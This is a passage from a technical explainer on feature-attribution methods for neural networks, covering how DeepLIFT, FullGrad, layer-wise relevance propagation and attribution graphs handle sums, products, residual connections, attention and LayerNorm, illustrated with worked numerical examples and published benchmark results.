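For $y = a + b$, the change is $\Delta a + \Delta b$, so both multipliers are 1. If $a$ rises by 3 and $b$ falls by 1, the sum rises by 2 and the shares are 3 and −1. There is no interaction to divide, and the gradient already gives the right answer. The same goes for differences and weighted sums, where the multipliers are the weights. A merge that averages its branches has multipliers of ½. (Averaging finished attribution maps is a different operation, because it happens outside the model.)

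Concatenation places the branches side by side. Each output copies one coordinate of one branch, so its multiplier is 1 and no contribution has to be split between the branches.

### Maximum

Let $a$ rise from 1 to 5 while $b$ falls from 3 to 2. The maximum goes from 3 to 5, a change of 2. At the input $a$ is larger, so the gradient is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, and the gradient rule, which multiplies each gradient by the change in its branch, attributes 4 to $a$. This is too much because the maximum started at 3, not at $a$'s starting value of 1. In general, the local error is how far the branch that is larger at the input was below the other branch at the reference. The gradient rule is exact if the same branch is larger at both the reference and the input, or if both branches start at zero.

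An early version of DeepLIFT, described in *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), avoids this error by giving the larger input a multiplier of $\Delta y / \Delta a$. That input's score is then the change in the output rather than the change in the input. In the example, $a$ gets 2 and $b$ gets 0.

This rule can fail in two cases. The first is a tie, because the proof assumes that only one input equals the maximum. If both branches end at 5, each receives the full change and the scores sum to twice the total. Shrikumar and colleagues let the software's gradient determine which input gets the credit, which solves the problem if the gradients of tied inputs sum to 1. The second case occurs when the input that ends up larger hasn't changed. Suppose $a$ stays at 3 while $b$ falls from 5 to 1. The maximum falls from 5 to 3, and the rule assigns the −2 to $a$, whose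 change is zero, so the multiplier would be −2 divided by 0.

The same paper has a better rule for maxout units, which output the largest of several affine functions of their inputs. It divides the straight line from the reference to the input into segments, so that one affine function is the largest throughout each segment. If segment $s$ covers a fraction $l(s)$ of the line and $w_x(s)$ is the coefficient of input $x$ there, the multiplier is

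$$m_x = \sum_s l(s)\,w_x(s).$$

This is integrated gradients for a single unit, computed exactly instead of with a numerical sum. It also takes little computation, because $n$ affine functions divide the line into at most $n$ segments. Their maximum is convex along the line, so each function can be the largest on only one segment.

A plain maximum is the case where the functions are $a$ and $b$ themselves. In the example, $a$ overtakes $b$ 40% of the way along the line, when both are 2.6. The multipliers are therefore 0.6 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, and the scores are 2.4 and −0.4. The output first falls from 3 to 2.6 with $b$, then rises to 5 with $a$. The rule also works when $a$ stays at 3. In that case $b$ is larger for half of the line, so its score is $\tfrac12 \cdot (-4) = -2$.

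Shapley values give a slightly different split. If $a$ changes first, the maximum rises by 2, and changing $b$ then has no effect. If $b$ changes first, the maximum falls by 1, and changing $a$ then raises it by 3.

| Rule for the maximum | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Larger input gets the output's change | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Straight path, or the maxout rule | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
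| Shapley | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Writing the maximum as $b + \max(0,\, a - b)$ also avoids the need for a special rule. The input to the ReLU goes from −2 to 3 and its output from 0 to 3, so Rescale uses a multiplier of 0.6. The scores are again 2.4 and −0.4.

### Products

Let $a$ rise from 1 to 3 and $b$ from 2 to 5. The product goes from 2 to 15, a change of 13. Multiplying out gives

$$\Delta y = b^0\,\Delta a + a^0\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b = 4 + 3 + 6.$$

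The gradient at the input counts the interaction of 6 twice and sums to 19. The gradient at the reference leaves it out and sums to 7. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT gives half of it to each factor, so the multiplier of each factor is the other factor's value halfway between reference and input:

$$m_a = b^0 + \tfrac12\Delta b, \qquad m_b = a^0 + \tfrac12\Delta a.$$

Here the multipliers are 3.5 and 2, which give scores of 7 and 6. This midpoint rule gives the same scores as both the Shapley value and the straight path, which gave different scores from each other for the maximum.

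| Rule for the product | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Gradient at the reference | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Interaction goes to $b$ | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Interaction goes to $a$ | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Midpoint | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Both factors often depend on the same input. Suppose $a = 1 + x$ and $b = 2 + 1.5x$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 2, which produces the values above. The midpoint rule gives $x$ a multiplier of 3.5 through $a$ and $2 \cdot 1.5 = 3$ through $b$, for a total of 6.5. Multiplying by the change in $x$ gives a score of 13, which completeness requires because $x$ is the only feature. Using the gradient at $x = 2$ as the multiplier would instead give a score of 19.

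Shrikumar and colleagues also give a rule that doesn't depend on the operation. Every input gets the same multiplier, $\Delta y$ divided by the sum of the inputs' changes. They intend it for functions with one input, such as the ReLU, where it becomes the Rescale rule. For a merge, it would usually keep the total, but the multiplier is undefined when the inputs' changes sum to zero. This happens if $a$ rises from 1 to 3 and $b$ falls from 5 to 3, even though their product rises from 5 to 9.

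### Three factors and more

Three factors have three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. The symmetric rule in *MambaLIFT* gives each factor its own first-order term, half of each two-way term that includes it, and a third of the three-way term. For a single product, each factor's total equals its Shapley value.

The rule also settles the earlier purchasing example, in which expenditure rose by 86. The two-way terms in that example are 11 for amount and price, 0.5 for amount and exchange rate, and 22 for price and exchange rate.

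| Rule | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric three-factor rule | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |
| (Amount × price), then exchange rate | 8.13 | 61.88 | 16.00 | 86 |
| (Price × exchange rate), then amount | 9.50 | 61.88 | 14.63 | 86 |
| (Exchange rate × amount), then price | 8.13 | 63.25 | 14.63 | 86 |

The last three rows apply the two-factor midpoint rule twice. They are exact, but the factor that joins last gets half of the three-way term while the other two get a quarter each. Writing `(a*p)*c` instead of `a*(p*c)` would therefore change the explanation without changing the model. Kakati and Puhan prove that averaging the three groupings gives the symmetric rule.

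They needed a three-factor rule for VMamba, an image classifier that scans an image as a sequence and carries a state $h_t$ from one step to the next:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \tau_t B_t u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the content read at step $t$, while $\tau_t$ and $B_t$ control how much of it enters the state. The model computes all three from the image. The factor $\bar A_t$, which also depends on $\tau_t$, controls how much of the old state is kept.

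On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, every exact way of splitting $\tau_t B_t u_t$ gave the correct total. The maps from the three groupings had rank correlations of at least 0.99 with the map from the symmetric rule. When the interactions went to whichever factor changed last, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.85 for the two orders tested. Without the interactions, the scores summed to −0.7% of the total change.

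The product $\bar A_t h_{t-1}$ was more sensitive to how its interaction was divided. Giving the whole interaction to the state produced a map that had a correlation of 0.94 with the midpoint map, but giving it to $\bar A_t$ reduced the correlation to 0.54. The difference between this second map and the midpoint map had a larger norm than the midpoint map. One likely reason for the sensitivity is that the state passes through this product at every step, so the effect of the choice compounds along the sequence.

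### When the target is the output itself

Some gradient methods have no reference run and aim for scores that sum to $f(x)$. Mehri and colleagues study merges under FullGrad, which scores the biases as well as the features. Let $D(f)$ be the sum of these scores, each of which is a value times a derivative. In this setting a branch is complete if $D(f) = f$. Because $D$ follows the ordinary rules of differentiation, two complete branches $u$ and $v$ satisfy

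$$D(u + v) = D(u) + D(v) = u + v,$$

$$D(uv) = v\,D(u) + u\,D(v) = 2uv,$$

$$D\!\left(\frac{u}{v}\right) = \frac{D(u)}{v} - \frac{u\,D(v)}{v^2} = 0.$$

With $u = 6$ and $v = 2$, the scores for $u + v$ add up to 8, which is correct. The scores for $uv$ add up to 24 instead of 12. The scores for $u/v$ add up to 0 instead of 3, because the numerator's 3 and the denominator's −3 cancel.

These totals again follow from Euler's theorem. Doubling all the features and biases doubles the sum, quadruples the product and leaves the quotient unchanged. Doubling them also doubles the maximum of two complete branches, so a maximum keeps the total. The earlier example had a gap of 2 because its branches had nonzero reference values.

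Doubling compounds when products follow one another. A term that has passed through three such products in succession counts eight times.

Mehri and colleagues prove that two changes to the backward pass repair the product while leaving the model's output alone. One weights the two routes by $w$ and $1 - w$:

$$w\,v\,D(u) + (1 - w)\,u\,D(v) = uv.$$

This works only if both branches are complete. The other repair freezes one factor, treating it as a constant in the backward pass. Freezing $u$ leaves only $u\,D(v)$, which equals $uv$ as long as $v$ is complete, whether or not $u$ is. Freezing the denominator also repairs the quotient, because the score is then $D(u)/v = u/v$.

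The SiLU activation, $x\,\sigma(x)$ with $\sigma$ the sigmoid, shows why the conditions differ. At $x = 1$ its output is 0.731, but gradient × input gives 0.928. Halving both routes gives 0.464, which also misses the total because the sigmoid branch isn't complete. Freezing the sigmoid gives 0.731, which matches the output.

Attribution methods commonly apply both repairs to the gated layers of language models, which multiply two parallel transformations of the same values. *RelP* (2025), a method for finding the parts of a language model behind a behaviour, halves the gradient at each such product $y$. In code, $y$ becomes $\tfrac12 y + \tfrac12[y]$, where the brackets mark a frozen copy, so the value of the product doesn't change. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this half rule to make the scores complete with a single backward pass. Once the other nonlinear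 parts are frozen, each factor is linear in the layer's input, so without the half rule the scores would count the product twice.

### What each repair hides

Any weights that sum to 1 keep the total, even 2 and −1. Equal weights split the credit equally between the factors even if one of them never changes. For example, suppose $y = cx$, where the network produces the constant $c$ from a bias. The half rule gives half of the output to $x$ and half to the bias, although the model is linear in $x$. The midpoint rule gives $x$ its full effect, because $c$ has the same value in both runs.

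The half rule is the midpoint rule with both reference values set to zero. With other references, it doesn't guarantee the total. For the product that rose from 2 to 15, half of the gradient rule's 19 is 9.5, which is 3.5 short of the actual change of 13. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) attributes a shift in a language model's predictions to a series of edits. It splits the signal equally at multiplicative gates, as the half rule does, but measures against a run without the edits, where the factors are generally not zero. Its scores can therefore miss the total change even if all the other rules are exact.

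Inputs that act only through a frozen factor get no credit. Suppose a branch has a value of 5 in both runs, and a gate multiplies it by 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. The output rises from 0 to 5 entirely because of the gate. If the gate is frozen, nothing gets credit for the rise, and the completeness gap is −5. If the target were $f(x)$ instead of the change in output, the scores would still sum to 5, but the unchanged branch would get all the credit. This problem doesn't arise in the SiLU example, because the same number feeds both factors.

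A frozen denominator has the same problem. If the numerator stays at 6 while the denominator falls from 3 to 2, the quotient rises from 2 to 3, but no feature gets credit for the increase.

We can avoid freezing if the quotient is defined at the reference. Let the numerator rise from 2 to 6 and the denominator from 1 to 2, so that the quotient again goes from 2 to 3. Treat the quotient as the numerator times the reciprocal of the denominator, which falls from 1 to ½. The midpoint rule attributes 3 to the numerator and −2 to the reciprocal, and Rescale passes the −2 on to the denominator. The straight path would attribute about 2.77 to the numerator and −1.77 to the denominator. Neither method works if the denominator is zero at the reference, because the quotient is undefined there.

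The earlier method MambaLRP freezes the factors that select what enters and leaves the state. Kakati and Puhan let these factors receive scores in VMamba and found that their combined contribution was negative in nine of the model's 14 blocks, while the contribution of the content carried through the state was positive in all 14. If the selection factors were frozen, the map would not attribute any of that negative effect to them.

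### Residual connections

A residual connection computes $y = x + F(x)$. The skip connection carries $x$ forward unchanged, and the block $F$ adds a correction. DeepLIFT needs no special rule for this merge because it is a sum. It adds the skip connection's multiplier of 1 to the multiplier through $F$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes down amounts of relevance instead of multipliers, so it has to decide how much goes each way. Its basic rule would divide the relevance in proportion to the two values that were added. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, test other ways to split it in ResNet50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks. Their ratio-based rule uses absolute values. If the skip connection contributes $h_s$ and the block contributes $h_m$, the skip connection receives

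$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R,$$

and the block receives the rest. Their symmetric rule gives each half. They also try sending everything through the block when the skip connection leaves its input unchanged. Here is how these rules would divide an output's relevance when it equals the output's value:

| Rule | Skip 4, block 1 | Skip 5, block −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (4, 1) | (5, −2) |
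| Ratio-based | (4, 1) | (2.14, 0.86) |
| Symmetric | (2.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Everything through the block | (0, 5) | (0, 3) |

Every row conserves the total, which is 5 in one case and 3 in the other. The ratio-based rule gives the same result as the basic rule when the two values have the same sign. When they have opposite signs, it gives positive relevance to a block that lowered the output, but it avoids dividing by a small number. In the earlier example with contributions of 10 and −9.9, where the basic rule gave 100 and −99, the ratio-based rule gives about 0.50 to each.

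The symmetric rule can credit a branch that contributed nothing. If the skip connection carries 0 and the block adds 5, each branch gets 2.5. DeepLIFT couldn't represent this split, since no multiplier turns a change of zero into 2.5.

Otsuki and colleagues compared the rules by adding an image's pixels back in order of their scores, then removing them in the same order, while tracking the predicted probability. Their main measure is the area under the curve for adding pixels minus the area under the curve for removing them. On ImageNet, with relevance flowing through all the skip connections, the ratio-based rule scored 0.545 and the symmetric rule 0.517. Both scored 0.510 when the unchanged skip connections received no relevance. Grad-CAM scored 0.371, and the older version of relevance propagation they tested scored 0.011.

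Some of this advantage comes from a later step that rounds the finished scores to eight levels. In a separate test, rounding raised the result from 0.376 to 0.510, a much bigger effect than any change of splitting rule. In a check on 100 images, the relevance that reached the input summed to the predicted probability before rounding, as intended, but the rounding formula does not guarantee that the sum stays the same.

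The skip connections can carry a lot of the total. VMamba's blocks also have residual connections, and Kakati and Puhan found that the unchanged path accounted for 38% to 84% of the relevance at each block's input, more than any other path. Sending all the relevance through the block's operations would keep the total but assign the unchanged path's share to operations that didn't produce it.

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, relax conservation instead. Dividing by a unit's summed input makes scores very large when the sum is close to zero, so their method, R-LRP, drops the division. The scores then sum to the output only up to an unknown factor. In a plain chain of layers, this doesn't change the ranking, because every score in a layer has the same factor.

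At a residual connection, however, the two branches can have different factors. Suppose the skip connection's scores should sum to 3 and the block's to 1, but they actually sum to 6 and 0.01. Adding them directly would make the skip connection count 600 times as much as the block instead of three times. Nyiri and Gibaru saw artefacts when they added the scores this way, so they rescale each branch before adding, so that its scores have the same sum at the start of the block as at the end.

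On ResNet50, the ε-rule overflowed because it repeatedly divided by small numbers, and it became stable only with an ε above 1, which spoiled the maps. R-LRP did not overflow, and the classifier recognised images more accurately from the pixels R-LRP ranked highest than from those the αβ-rule ranked highest. But R-LRP's rescaling at each skip connection divides by the sum of a branch's scores, which can be close to zero when positive and negative scores cancel. Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge that this is the only place where their method still divides by small values.

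## What happens at attention and normalisation, where elements mix?

Language models and many image classifiers are transformers, which represent each token (a word, part of a word or a patch of an image) as a vector of numbers and update these vectors layer by layer. Attention moves information between tokens and LayerNorm rescales a whole vector at once, so neither acts on each coordinate separately. Gradient × input doesn't preserve the sum of the attributions through either operation.

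An attention head gives each token $j$ a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens:

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,v_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{q_{kj}}}.$$

The vector $v_i$ is called the value of token $i$. The score $q_{ij}$ is the dot product of token $i$'s key vector and token $j$'s query vector. Linear layers compute the keys, queries and values from the tokens' vectors. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

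LayerNorm takes a list of numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by roughly their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

When two branches merge element-wise, an attribution method only has to split each output's change between two numbers. In a LayerNorm over 1,000 numbers, each of the 1,000 outputs depends on all 1,000 inputs, which are far too many for an exact Shapley split.

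### How gradient × input loses the total

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what each operation does to the sum of the gradient × input scores. Write $R(x_i)$ for the score of $x_i$. For LayerNorm, they prove that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)} \sum_i R(y_i).$$

If the variance is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, only about 0.001% of the total gets through. As with quotients, this is because doubling the inputs hardly changes the output.

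Scores can sum to nearly zero without being small individually. Suppose the inputs to a LayerNorm are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, so LayerNorm leaves them unchanged if we ignore $\varepsilon$. For the third output, which is 1, gradient × input gives the four inputs scores of 0, 0, ½ and −½.

At an attention head, the total usually changes by a covariance. Let $x_i$ be the tokens that the head reads from and $x'_j$ the tokens that supply the queries. Ali and colleagues treat the linear layer that produces the values as a separate step, so here the values are the $x_i$ themselves:

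$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The covariance is between the tokens' scores and their vectors, with the attention weights as probabilities. Ali and colleagues assume that both have mean zero, but their derivation gives this equation without that assumption. It also shows that the values receive the whole total and that the extra terms come from the keys and queries, which receive one covariance term each.

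For example, suppose one query attends to two tokens with scores of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and 0, so that the weights are ¾ and ¼. The values are single numbers:

| | Values 4 and 0 | Values 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 1 |
| Credit to the values | 3 | 1 |
| Credit to the keys | 0.824 | −0.824 |
| Credit to the query | 0.824 | −0.824 |
| Sum | 4.648 | −0.648 |

In the second column, the output is positive but the attributions sum to a negative number. Ali and colleagues saw something similar in a transformer that classifies handwritten digits, where the sums were almost anticorrelated with the model's outputs.

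### Freezing the weights and denominators

They fix this by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators as constants when computing the gradient. Attention is then a linear function of the values, and LayerNorm only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a constant, so gradient × input preserves the total through both operations. In the LayerNorm example, the scores become ¼, ¼, ¾ and −¼, which sum to 1. In the attention example, only the values receive attribution, so the sums are 3 and 1.

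The repair takes a few lines of code and speeds up the calculation, because there is less to differentiate. Ali and colleagues found that with this repair, the scores for a sentiment model and the digit model summed to nearly the right total. They attribute the small remaining gaps to biases.

They also tested the two repairs separately. Starting from a blank input, they restored its parts in order of their attribution scores and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. On SST-2, a set of movie reviews, the average for gradient × input was 0.847. Freezing the attention weights raised it to 0.855, freezing the denominators raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. The combination did best on all nine data sets. Freezing only the attention weights sometimes lowered the average slightly, as on the longer IMDB reviews, where it fell from 0.920 to 0.911.

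Freezing the attention weights gives queries and keys no credit. A token can still get credit through its value, but not for making the head attend to one place instead of another. Suppose the two values stay at 4 and 0 while a change in the query moves the weights from (¼, ¾) to (¾, ¼). The output rises from 1 to 3 entirely because of the query. With frozen weights, the query gets 0, so the rise goes unexplained, as it did with the frozen gate earlier. Measured against the change in output, the completeness gap is −2.

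With a reference run, we can avoid freezing by splitting the softmax into simple steps: exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. Each step has an exact rule from DeepLIFT or its midpoint rule for products. In this example the exponentials go from $(1, 3)$ to $(3, 1)$, and the rules attribute 1 to the rise in the first token's score and 1 to the fall in the second's. These sum to the change of 2. LayerNorm can be split into simple steps in the same way.

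*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies a similar idea to layer-wise relevance propagation. It defines a rule for each elementary tensor operation instead of each type of layer, so a new type of layer needs no new rule if it consists of operations that already have one.

### Sending relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat et al. (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend relevance propagation to the attention weights, which Ali and colleagues freeze. Their rules split a head's relevance equally between the values and the attention weights. The weights' share goes back through the softmax to the scores, where it is split equally between the queries and the keys. They tested the method on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and report that its explanations were more faithful than those of the alternatives.

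The softmax step doesn't keep the total. If $R(p_i)$ is the relevance of weight $i$ for one query, the score $q_i$ receives

$$R(q_i) = q_i\Bigl(R(p_i) - p_i\sum_k R(p_k)\Bigr).$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that this is gradient × input applied to the softmax. In the earlier example with values of 4 and 0, the first value and its weight each receive 1.5 of the output of 3. The first score then receives $1.10 \times (1.5 - \tfrac34 \times 1.5) \approx 0.41$ and the second receives 0. The remaining 1.09 is lost, so the final attributions sum to about 1.91 instead of 3. If both tokens had scores of 0, the entire half assigned to the weights would be lost.

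Relevance can also be lost in how a transformer handles token positions. A transformer needs information about the order of its tokens, and one common way to provide it is to add a position vector to each token's vector. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier relevance methods for transformers overlook this positional encoding, which breaks conservation. When Ali and colleagues checked the totals, they avoided this problem by scoring the combined vectors.

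*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the softmax rule makes explanations worse. They compared AttnLRP against freezing the attention weights on BERT, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned to classify movie reviews. Their standard was leave-one-out, or occlusion with one token masked at a time. For each review, they correlated each method's scores with the leave-one-out scores, then averaged the correlations over reviews.

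| | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

You and colleagues suggest that part of the error comes from replacing the softmax with its tangent. The tangent can be far off when scores change a lot. If two tokens both score 10, each has a weight of ½. The tangent predicts that lowering the first token's score to 0 would reduce its weight by 2.5, but the weight can't fall by more than ½.

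They also tried freezing only some of the layers. On SST, freezing the last six gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than freezing all twelve. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers, but the IMDB results fit this less well. There, freezing only the last two layers reduced the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the highest correlations, about 0.30, came from freezing the first seven to nine.

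Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for methods that are supposed to divide a total, because it is a form of occlusion and its own scores don't add up to that total. Multiplying every score by ten would also leave the correlation unchanged, so the correlation can't show whether the scores have the right total. You and colleagues ran a second test that removed tokens in order of their scores, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and compared the damage. AttnLRP did slightly better than frozen weights on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75). Leave-one-out did worse than both, scoring 0.78 on SST and 3.14 on IMDB. The evidence for freezing is therefore strongest for approximating occlusion on short reviews, and it comes from one model.

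Their other objection is that, under the half-and-half rule, the scores for a product of three factors depend on which two the network multiplies first, as in the purchasing example. To test this on attention, they removed the softmax from a small digit classifier, so that it could multiply queries, keys and values in either order and compute the same function. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, while the correlations for AttnLRP's scores were close to zero.

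### Measured gaps in vision transformers

Mehri and colleagues measured how far the sum of each method's scores was from the correct total, using 100 ImageNet photographs and seven image classifiers from different model families. Their method, Libra FullGrad, freezes attention weights and LayerNorm denominators, as Ali and colleagues do. It also repairs the gated layers and gives every bias a score.

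| Method | Average gap | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8.3 | 1.3 to 13.6 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 6.2 | 4.0 to 8.5 |
| FullGrad | 11.0 | 6.7 to 19.8 |
| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 2.2 to 38.2 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 216.1 | 7.8 to 1233.1 |
| Libra FullGrad | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gaps are absolute values in the units of the class score, not percentages. A method that gave every pixel zero would have a gap as large as the class score. Integrated gradients' attributions don't sum to the change from a zero baseline only because 50 steps are too few. Libra FullGrad's gap of zero follows from the algebra, so Mehri and colleagues treat the measurement as a check on their code.

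The large number for Ali and colleagues' rules comes mostly from one model, EVA2-S, where the gap was 1,233. This model has gated layers that multiply two branches, and the rules don't correct for this multiplication. Each such layer can double the total, which probably explains the large gap. The rules also leave out the biases.

Ali and colleagues' rules had a larger gap than gradient × input on every model, but they ranked image regions better. Mehri and colleagues tested the rankings by hiding the regions ranked highest first and measuring how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. Higher scores mean a faster fall. Averaged over the seven models, gradient × input scored 30.7 and the rules scored 39.8. AttnLRP scored 44.9, and gradient × input with all of Mehri and colleagues' repairs scored 45.1.

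An ablation on EVA2-S shows which repairs matter for the ranking. The second column measures how well the highest scores match the outlines of objects.

| Version | Deletion score | Match with object outlines |
|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| No bias scores | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| No repair of activation functions | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| No repair of multiplied branches | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| No attention repair | 65.2 | 72.2 |
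| No LayerNorm repair | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| No attention or LayerNorm repair | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| No repairs | 48.0 | 51.5 |

The LayerNorm repair matters most on the deletion test, as it did in Ali and colleagues' tests. The total is exact only if biases also receive scores, but omitting those scores hardly affects either result. The repairs also interact. Omitting both the attention and LayerNorm repairs did less harm on the deletion test than omitting the LayerNorm repair alone.

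This ablation uses a version called FullGrad+, which adds the maps from every layer. Each layer's map already accounts for the output, apart from the biases' share, so FullGrad+ counts it many times, and its scores don't sum to the output even with every repair in place. The exact total in the first table therefore comes from a different method than the ablation results.

### Attribution graphs

These measurements, from 2024, concern image classifiers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, used freezing to trace how the internal parts of a language model affect one another. They start with the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers between the attention layers that process each token separately. A single MLP unit often responds to many unrelated things, so they train a second network, a cross-layer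 transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with units that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret. The researchers call these units features, but the units are internal to the network, unlike the input features discussed so far.

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators. Where the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, they add the difference as a constant called an error node. The direct effect of a node $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then linear and equals $a_s w_{st}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{st}$ is the combined weight of all the frozen routes between them. These effects are the edges of an attribution graph. The edges into a feature sum exactly to its preactivation, the number that determines whether and how strongly the feature is active.

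Suppose a feature receives 3 and −2 from two earlier features and 1 from an error node. The sum, 2, is exactly the feature's preactivation. The two would match even if the transcoder were useless, because the error nodes make up whatever is missing.

Ameisen and colleagues' "completeness score" instead measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources other than error nodes. It uses absolute values, so in this example the non-error share is 5 out of 6, or 83%, although the error node supplies half of the signed sum. For one prompt on an 18-layer research model, the score was 0.80, which means that error nodes accounted for a fifth of the weighted input, not that the attributions fell a fifth short of their total.

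The replacement score, a stricter measure, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. It was 0.61 for the same prompt. The share shrinks with each step in a chain, so if 80% of each node's input comes from non-error nodes, 64% remains after two steps. Using a separate transcoder for each layer tends to create longer chains. For the same prompt, this gave a similar completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

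Freezing the attention weights can leave out the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" if an Aunt Sally appears earlier in the text. The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows information coming from option B, but not how the model picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless".

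Freezing the denominators may also make the model's predictions less accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of a feature, the frozen model predicted the direction of the effects on later layers better than their size. The errors in size could become enormous after several layers. The researchers suspect the frozen denominators are responsible, since a real LayerNorm would rescale a vector that had grown too large.

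### Explaining where a head attends

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) recovered part of the missing explanation. It describes the vectors used to compute each query and key as sums of features, plus a bias and an error term. An attention score is a product of the query and key sides, so it is exactly the sum of the contributions from every pair of terms, one from each side. If the query side is $2 + 1$ and the key side is $3 - 1$, the score is 6, and the four pairs contribute 6, −2, 3 and −1. Because each contribution belongs to a pair, the method doesn't need a rule for splitting it between the query and the key.

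Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge of the graph, to find which heads' scores to examine. For "Aunt Sally", the scores in the relevant heads had large contributions from pairs with a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle on both the query and key sides. Removing this feature from the key side in those heads made Claude 3.5 Haiku predict common aunts' names instead of copying "Sally". In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer.

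They found a less expected mechanism when they asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour in the question fitted, and others when it didn't. The model did not seem to work out the right colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

These attributions explain the score before the softmax, not the attention weight. A token with a score of 2 gets 88% of the attention if the only other token scores 0, but 27% if the other scores 3. The attributions for its score sum to 2 in both cases. To explain the weight, we also need to know why the other tokens scored as they did, and Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find the comparisons that matter. Error nodes can still hide a step, as they did when the researchers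 tried to trace where the correct-answer features came from. The new graphs also use a different kind of feature, for which effects through the MLPs are no longer linear.

UNPACK, the method in *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), sends credit back through the attention scores without training a second network. It first divides a head's credit among the tokens the head read from, then divides each token's share among the earlier parts of the model in proportion to what they added to the attention score. This preserves the total except where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. In those cases, a minimum value for the denominator keeps the attributions from becoming huge, much like the stabiliser in relevance propagation. The basic version sends credit only through the keys. Another version gives the keys, queries and values a third of the credit each,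 which preserves the total regardless of which of them mattered.

One test of UNPACK used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Alice". On GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, "Alice" received the most credit in 97 of 100 prompts. Copying the name could explain this result, so the test also compared the two mentions of "Bob". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 small uses the second mention to detect the repeated name and rule it out as the answer. In UNPACK's scores, the first "Bob" kept its credit for promoting its own name and the second lost it. This pattern disappeared when the sentence contained three different names. The pattern also appeared in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

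## How should several attribution maps be combined?

A single prediction can have several complete attribution maps. An analyst may have used several references or paths, or the model may be an ensemble or have many outputs. People usually want to look at one map, so they combine the scores feature by feature. Take the maps $(4, 1, -2)$ and $(0, 2, 1)$, which both sum to 3:

| Rule | Combined map | Sum |
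|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2, 1.5, −0.5) | 3 |
| Maximum | (4, 2, 1) | 7 |
| Minimum | (0, 1, −2) | −1 |
| Product | (0, 2, −2) | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | 5 |

Only the mean keeps the total.

### Why it has to be a weighted average

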